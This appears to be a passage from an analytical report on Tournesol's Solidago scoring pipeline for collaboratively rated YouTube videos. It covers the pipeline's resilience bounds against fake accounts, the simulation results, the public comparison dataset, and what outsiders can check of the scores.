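Hoang and colleagues' own bound corresponds to the middle column, where two contributors cannot get a video recommended but three might. With the strengths that produce a 20% quantile, it would take nine contributors. These are upper limits, and a video scores lower if its raters' scaled scores are lower.

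When no trusted person has rated a video, the cap on voting rights keeps unknown accounts just below the limit. They share at most 2 in voting rights, so even a million of them could not push the video past 19.6. But if one of those accounts had a single vouch from a pretrusted contributor, and so a trust of about 0.107, their total voting rights could rise to 2.12 and the displayed score to 20.7, again with an upward strength of 1. With the weaker pull, the same accounts would get the video to about 5.

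All of this applies only to aggregation, and Hoang and colleagues claim no end-to-end guarantee for Solidago. Contributors can affect one another's trust through vouches, and members of the reference group influence the scale of everybody's scores, including scores for videos those members have never compared. In the original Mehestan, Allouah and colleagues gave each averaging step a resilience constant of $L/7$ so that the steps' combined effect would be at most $L$. Tournesol's documented settings use 0.1 for each of Mehestan, the zero shift, standardisation and aggregation, so a contributor's total effect could exceed the aggregation bound.

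### Simulations of Mehestan

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on 150 simulated voters and 300 items, whose true scores they drew from a normal distribution. Honest voters all had the same preferences, but each voter's scale was randomly stretched and shifted. They varied the chance that a voter scored any given item, and measured the correlation between each method's results and the true scores over 20 random seeds. They also biased which scores were missing by removing the best 20% of items from half the voters' data and the worst 20% from the other half's.

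Taking the median of the raw scores failed. Normalising each voter's scores separately and then taking the median did better, but could not recover the true scores even when voters scored more items. Mehestan recovered them once there was enough data. With very few scores per voter, it did worse than separate normalisation because too many pairs of voters had scored none of the same items. If each voter scores a random 2% of 300 items, two voters share an average of 0.12 items. At 10%, they share an average of three.

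These results are far better than the theorem suggests. Among 300 different scores, the largest gap is at least 299 times the smallest, so with $L=0.1$ the formula requires over seven million scorers per item. An item in the simulation had about twelve scorers when the chance of scoring was 10%. The theorem's condition is sufficient for a good approximation but evidently far from necessary.

In further tests, the researchers drew the true scores from uniform and Cauchy distributions. The Cauchy distribution produces occasional extreme values, which squash all the other scores together when each voter's scale runs from 0 to 1. Separate normalisation did very badly there, while Mehestan was less affected. Mehestan also did better when voters saw only part of the range, even when each voter could score only the top 60% or only the bottom 60% of items.

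The malicious voters all submitted the same set of random scores, covering every item, while honest voters scored about 8% of the items. If a tenth of the 150 voters were malicious, the average item would have 15 malicious scores and about 11 honest ones. Mehestan with $L=0.1$ tolerated such voters better than a version with no limit on influence, which did poorly, and the limit reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest. But random scores are a mild attack, since a real attacker would choose which videos to target and might aim at the scaling step. The honest voters also agreed about everything, which makes malicious scores easier to outweigh than if honest voters disagreed.

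### Simulations of the whole pipeline

Hoang and colleagues ran all six modules on synthetic data with 30 contributors and 50 or 100 videos, using 100 random seeds. One experiment varied the share of trustworthy contributors. The other varied engagement bias, people's tendency to compare videos according to how much they like them. In both, the researchers measured how well Solidago's global scores correlated with the true ones.

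They found a trade-off between resilience and accuracy. Tighter limits on each contributor's influence protect the scores when many contributors are untrustworthy, but they also restrict honest contributors, which makes the scores less accurate when the data is good. A platform that expects few attacks would therefore prefer a larger $L$, which loosens the limits. The best value depends on the share of dishonest contributors, which nobody knows in practice.

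Every pretrusted contributor in the simulations was honest, which was an important advantage for Solidago. The experiments therefore do not show what happens when an attacker controls an address at a trusted domain. Thirty contributors are also too few to test a reference group of up to 100, or a video on which a thousand unknown accounts oppose a hundred trusted ones.

Hoang and colleagues also aggregated with the regularized median in these runs, although the documented default is the 20% quantile. The two methods can give opposite results for a video that a quarter of its raters dislike, so the findings can't be applied to the deployed settings without further tests. Anyone can run such tests by editing the settings files of the two experiments that Tournesol includes with Solidago. A useful first test would use the 20% quantile and make some pretrusted contributors dishonest.

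## The public comparison dataset, its use in research and what outsiders can check

The comparisons that contributors publish on Tournesol show, at least in part, how real people compare videos. Solidago's simulations cannot show this because they start from true scores that the researchers made up.

### What the download contains

In 2021, Hoang and colleagues released the public comparisons as one zipped CSV file, a plain-text table. The file's name contained "latest" and no date, so anyone checking an old score needs a copy from that time. The data covers the main question and the nine optional criteria, with many gaps because contributors can skip any of them.

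The slider ran from 0 to 100 in 2021 and now runs from −10 to 10. Subtracting 50 from an old value and dividing by 5 converts it to the current scale. Contributors could also rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 3. Tournesol recorded how long they took and how they moved the slider, to help learn which answers were thoughtful, and asked for their degrees, expertise and demographic details. Solidago requires none of this information, since its inputs, according to Tournesol's documentation, are the accounts with their pretrust marks, the vouches, the list of videos, the privacy settings and the judgments.

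Alongside the 2021 licence, CC BY-SA, Hoang and colleagues asked people not to use the data for targeted advertising and to avoid giving contributors a reason to lie. If a company paid video makers according to these comparisons, for example, some contributors could profit from dishonest answers, which would make the data worse for everybody.

According to Tournesol's paper on Solidago, over 10,000 active contributors had made over 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos by September 2024. That is an average of about 19 comparisons per contributor and, since each comparison involves two videos, about 11 per video. The totals include private comparisons, so the public dataset is smaller.

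One private rating can remove many comparisons from the public data, because Tournesol withholds every comparison the contributor made with that video. Someone who makes a random fifth of their ratings private hides about 36% of their comparisons. The hidden comparisons are probably not a random sample, because people have most reason to hide what they think of videos about their government or employer. The public data may therefore be least complete on politics.

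### Patterns in the real data

Contributors' scores were very heavy-tailed after scaling, meaning that a small fraction lay very far from the rest. Hoang and colleagues found many that were more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. Such scores can make up at most one in 900, but a normal distribution would have practically none. Solidago therefore measures the spread of scores with a 90% quantile. When Hoang and colleagues tried the median deviation instead, many displayed individual scores ended up at −100 or 100.

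They also observed that most of the videos people compare are good. Tournesol's settings assume that only 15% of rated videos are less worth recommending than a random YouTube video. Hoang and colleagues chose this setting partly because it puts most individual scores at around 50 on the displayed scale. Finding scores of about 50 in the data therefore does not confirm that the videos are good. A better test would be to ask contributors to compare rated videos with randomly chosen ones.

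In one experiment, Hoang and colleagues used only the public dataset. They kept the 484 videos with at least 100 comparisons from at least 10 contributors, and varied the aggregation quantile from 0.1 to 0.8. They also raised the aggregation constant $L$ from 0.1 to 100, which almost removes the pull towards zero, so that a video's number of raters would matter less. They tracked the ranks of 100 of these videos. The videos with the "most negative ranking change" were political or about polarising subjects such as eating meat.

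This is the intended effect if those videos lost rank as the quantile went down, since a low quantile gives more weight to the people who dislike a video. If they lost rank as the quantile went up, the software would be doing the opposite. The printed formula would also do the opposite, because its upward and downward strengths appear to be swapped.

Discussing graphs of Tournesol's real scores, Hoang and colleagues also note that with $L=0.2$ a global score can exceed 40 with only three contributors. A 20% quantile requires an upward strength of 1/4, at which three contributors could raise a video's score to 14.8 at most. With an upward strength of 1, they could raise it to 51.4. So either the graphs used the median, or the software was pulling scores upwards at full strength. An outsider could find out which by reading the aggregation code and repeating the experiment.

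Even if the quantile works as intended, the experiment covers unusual videos. A video with 100 comparisons has about nine times the average number, and with the deployed $L$ of 0.1, the number of raters strongly affects a video's score.

### Research that uses the data

Much of the research connected with Tournesol does not analyse its data. The table covers four papers by people close to the project.

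| Paper | Data | Authors who list Tournesol as an affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Founding paper, 2021 | Real | 15 of 16 |
| Solidago, 2024 | Real and synthetic | 7 of 9 |
| Monotone models that generalise, 2025 | Synthetic | 3 of 4 |
| Combining ratings and comparisons, 2026 | Synthetic | 3 of 5 |

The founding paper includes an early look at how contributors use the slider, and the Solidago paper reports the observations above. In the 2025 paper, Fageot and colleagues named the collaborative scoring of social media content as a direct application of their model, but they tested the model on invented preferences. In the 2026 paper, Fageot and colleagues cited Tournesol as an example of a system that collects comparisons, and again used synthetic data with known true scores.

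Synthetic data is useful because nobody knows the true score of a real video, so nobody can measure the error in an estimate of it. But real comparisons can still test a model's predictions. A researcher could hide a tenth of each contributor's comparisons, fit the model to the rest, and see how well it predicts the hidden ones. This would test Solidago's assumption, which was built into the simulations, that all slider positions are equally likely when two videos are equally good.

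Hoang and colleagues also suggest comparing contributors who answer only the main question with those who go through all the criteria, who have probably thought harder about their answer. This might show whether careful thought changes what people want to recommend, but the study would have to allow for the possibility that careful people are different to begin with.

Independent use of the dataset appears to be slight. In *Script for dataset*, Florent_S (2024) proposed adding a Python script to a GitLab project to download and combine data from Tournesol and YouTube. This suggests that somebody wanted to work with the data, but the proposal reports no findings.

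### Recomputing a global score

An outsider who wants to recompute a video's global score can get the code, the public comparisons and the settings, but the published settings do not all agree. For the reference group that sets the common scale, Tournesol's documented default is a minimum activity level of 10, while the simulations used 1. The 2024 paper also requires members of this group to have a trust score of at least 0.1. Mehestan's resilience constant is 0.1 in the documentation and 1 in the resilience experiment. Reproducing the score from a particular day would require the software version and settings that the server used that day.

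Trust is harder to recompute. LipschiTrust needs every vouch and a pretrust mark for each account, and the public list of trusted domains does not reveal who has an address at one of them. With published trust scores, an outsider could skip this step, but would then be relying on Tournesol's calculation. With the complete set of vouches as well, they could check it without seeing any email addresses. For each account they would subtract the trust that came from vouches, and the remainder should be 0.8 for a pretrusted contributor and 0 for anyone else. (This does not work for accounts at the maximum of 1.)

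The private comparisons are the main obstacle to outside checks. Privacy protects contributors who fear retaliation but, as Hoang and colleagues acknowledge, it also prevents third parties from auditing the comparisons. For example, anyone could notice twenty accounts that give identical answers publicly, but only Tournesol could notice them if they answered privately.

Private comparisons also affect the scores of videos that a contributor rates publicly. Suppose a contributor prefers A to C by 5 on the slider and A to B by 10, but rates B privately. From the public comparison alone, Solidago's model gives A a score of about 0.86 and C about −0.86. With both comparisons, A gets about 3.7, C about 1.7 and B about −5.5. An outsider with only the public data would rank A and C in the right order but give C a negative score instead of a clearly positive one.

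### What can still be checked

The automated tests and simulations in Tournesol's repository check that Solidago behaves as expected on known inputs, but they cannot show that the live server runs the same software.

Outsiders can test the preference-learning step on real data from contributors who rate everything publicly. They first need to undo the final conversion to the displayed scale in the published individual scores. Scaling stretches and shifts all of a contributor's scores together, so if the gap between videos A and B is twice the gap between B and C in the recomputed scores, it should also be twice as large in the published ones. Agreement across dozens of videos would be strong evidence that this step ran correctly. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because the contributor may have private comparisons that outsiders cannot see.

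Lipschitz resilience limits how much the missing data can change global scores. Two private raters with voting rights of 0.4 each can move a video's score by at most 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08, in the aggregation step. For a score near zero, that is about 8 points on the displayed scale, which could decide whether the video reaches the threshold of 20. To use this limit, an outsider would need to know how many people rated the video privately and what voting rights they had. The limit also excludes these raters' effect on other people's voting rights and on the common scale, and the effect of hidden comparisons by public raters.

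The overall pattern of scores is easier to reproduce. Hoang and colleagues graphed score distributions from the full dataset and report that the public data gives similar graphs. However, two datasets can have the same distribution of scores and still rank individual videos differently.

In the longer term, Hoang and colleagues propose distributed verification, in which contributors would run parts of the computation on their own machines and no longer have to trust that Tournesol's server runs the algorithms correctly. Solidago already runs on a modest server, so the computing power should be easy to find. Privacy is the harder problem, because contributors can't be given other people's private comparisons without making them less private. Contributors could verify the steps that use public data, or Tournesol could adopt a cryptographic method that proves a calculation correct without revealing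 its inputs. Neither approach would show that the private comparisons came from honest people.

### Who takes part

Tournesol's contributors are self-selected volunteers who mostly choose which videos they compare. A high score therefore means a video did well among these people, and it may be a poor guide to what the public would recommend. More comparisons from the same kinds of people would make the scores more precise without making them more representative.

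Hoang and colleagues propose "Bayesian voting" to correct the biases they suspect among contributors. The platform would predict how non-participants would have voted, based on contributors who resemble them. In effect, contributors from under-represented groups would get more weight. If a group made up half of the population but only a tenth of contributors, each contributor from that group would need nine times the weight of any other contributor.

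Hoang and colleagues point out that this would encourage attackers to claim membership of such groups. In the example, a fake account could become nine times as influential by falsely claiming to belong to one. The method also assumes that the few contributors from a group think like the rest of it, which is doubtful when they chose to join a platform that most of the group did not join.

Another proposal is liquid democracy, in which people can delegate their vote to somebody they trust. This would help supporters who have no time to compare videos, but not people who have never heard of Tournesol. It could also concentrate influence in a few popular delegates. Hoang and colleagues also want to work with institutions such as Amnesty and the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, to find out what their members recommend. That would add expertise but would probably make the contributors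 even less typical of the public.

### Whether Tournesol changes what people watch

Tournesol aims to change which information reaches people, but its dataset records users' judgments, not what they watch. In 2024, Hoang and colleagues wrote that the platform's effect on viewing habits still needed study, and called for experiments to measure it. They had not formally collected feedback on Solidago, though several active users told them that it interpreted their comparisons much better than the previous system.

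User numbers are a poor measure of whether Tournesol's recommendations influence what people watch. An undated copy of the Firefox page for its extension lists 1,916 users, but someone can install the extension and ignore its recommendations. Finding that users watch highly rated videos wouldn't be enough either. Contributors compare videos they have already seen, so their viewing affects the scores, just as the scores can affect their viewing.

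A randomised experiment could separate the two. The extension could show recommendations to a random half of consenting users and compare what the two halves watch. With 1,916 Firefox users, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations or more, a fairly small effect. The result would apply to people who had already installed the extension, who are probably more receptive to its recommendations than most YouTube viewers.
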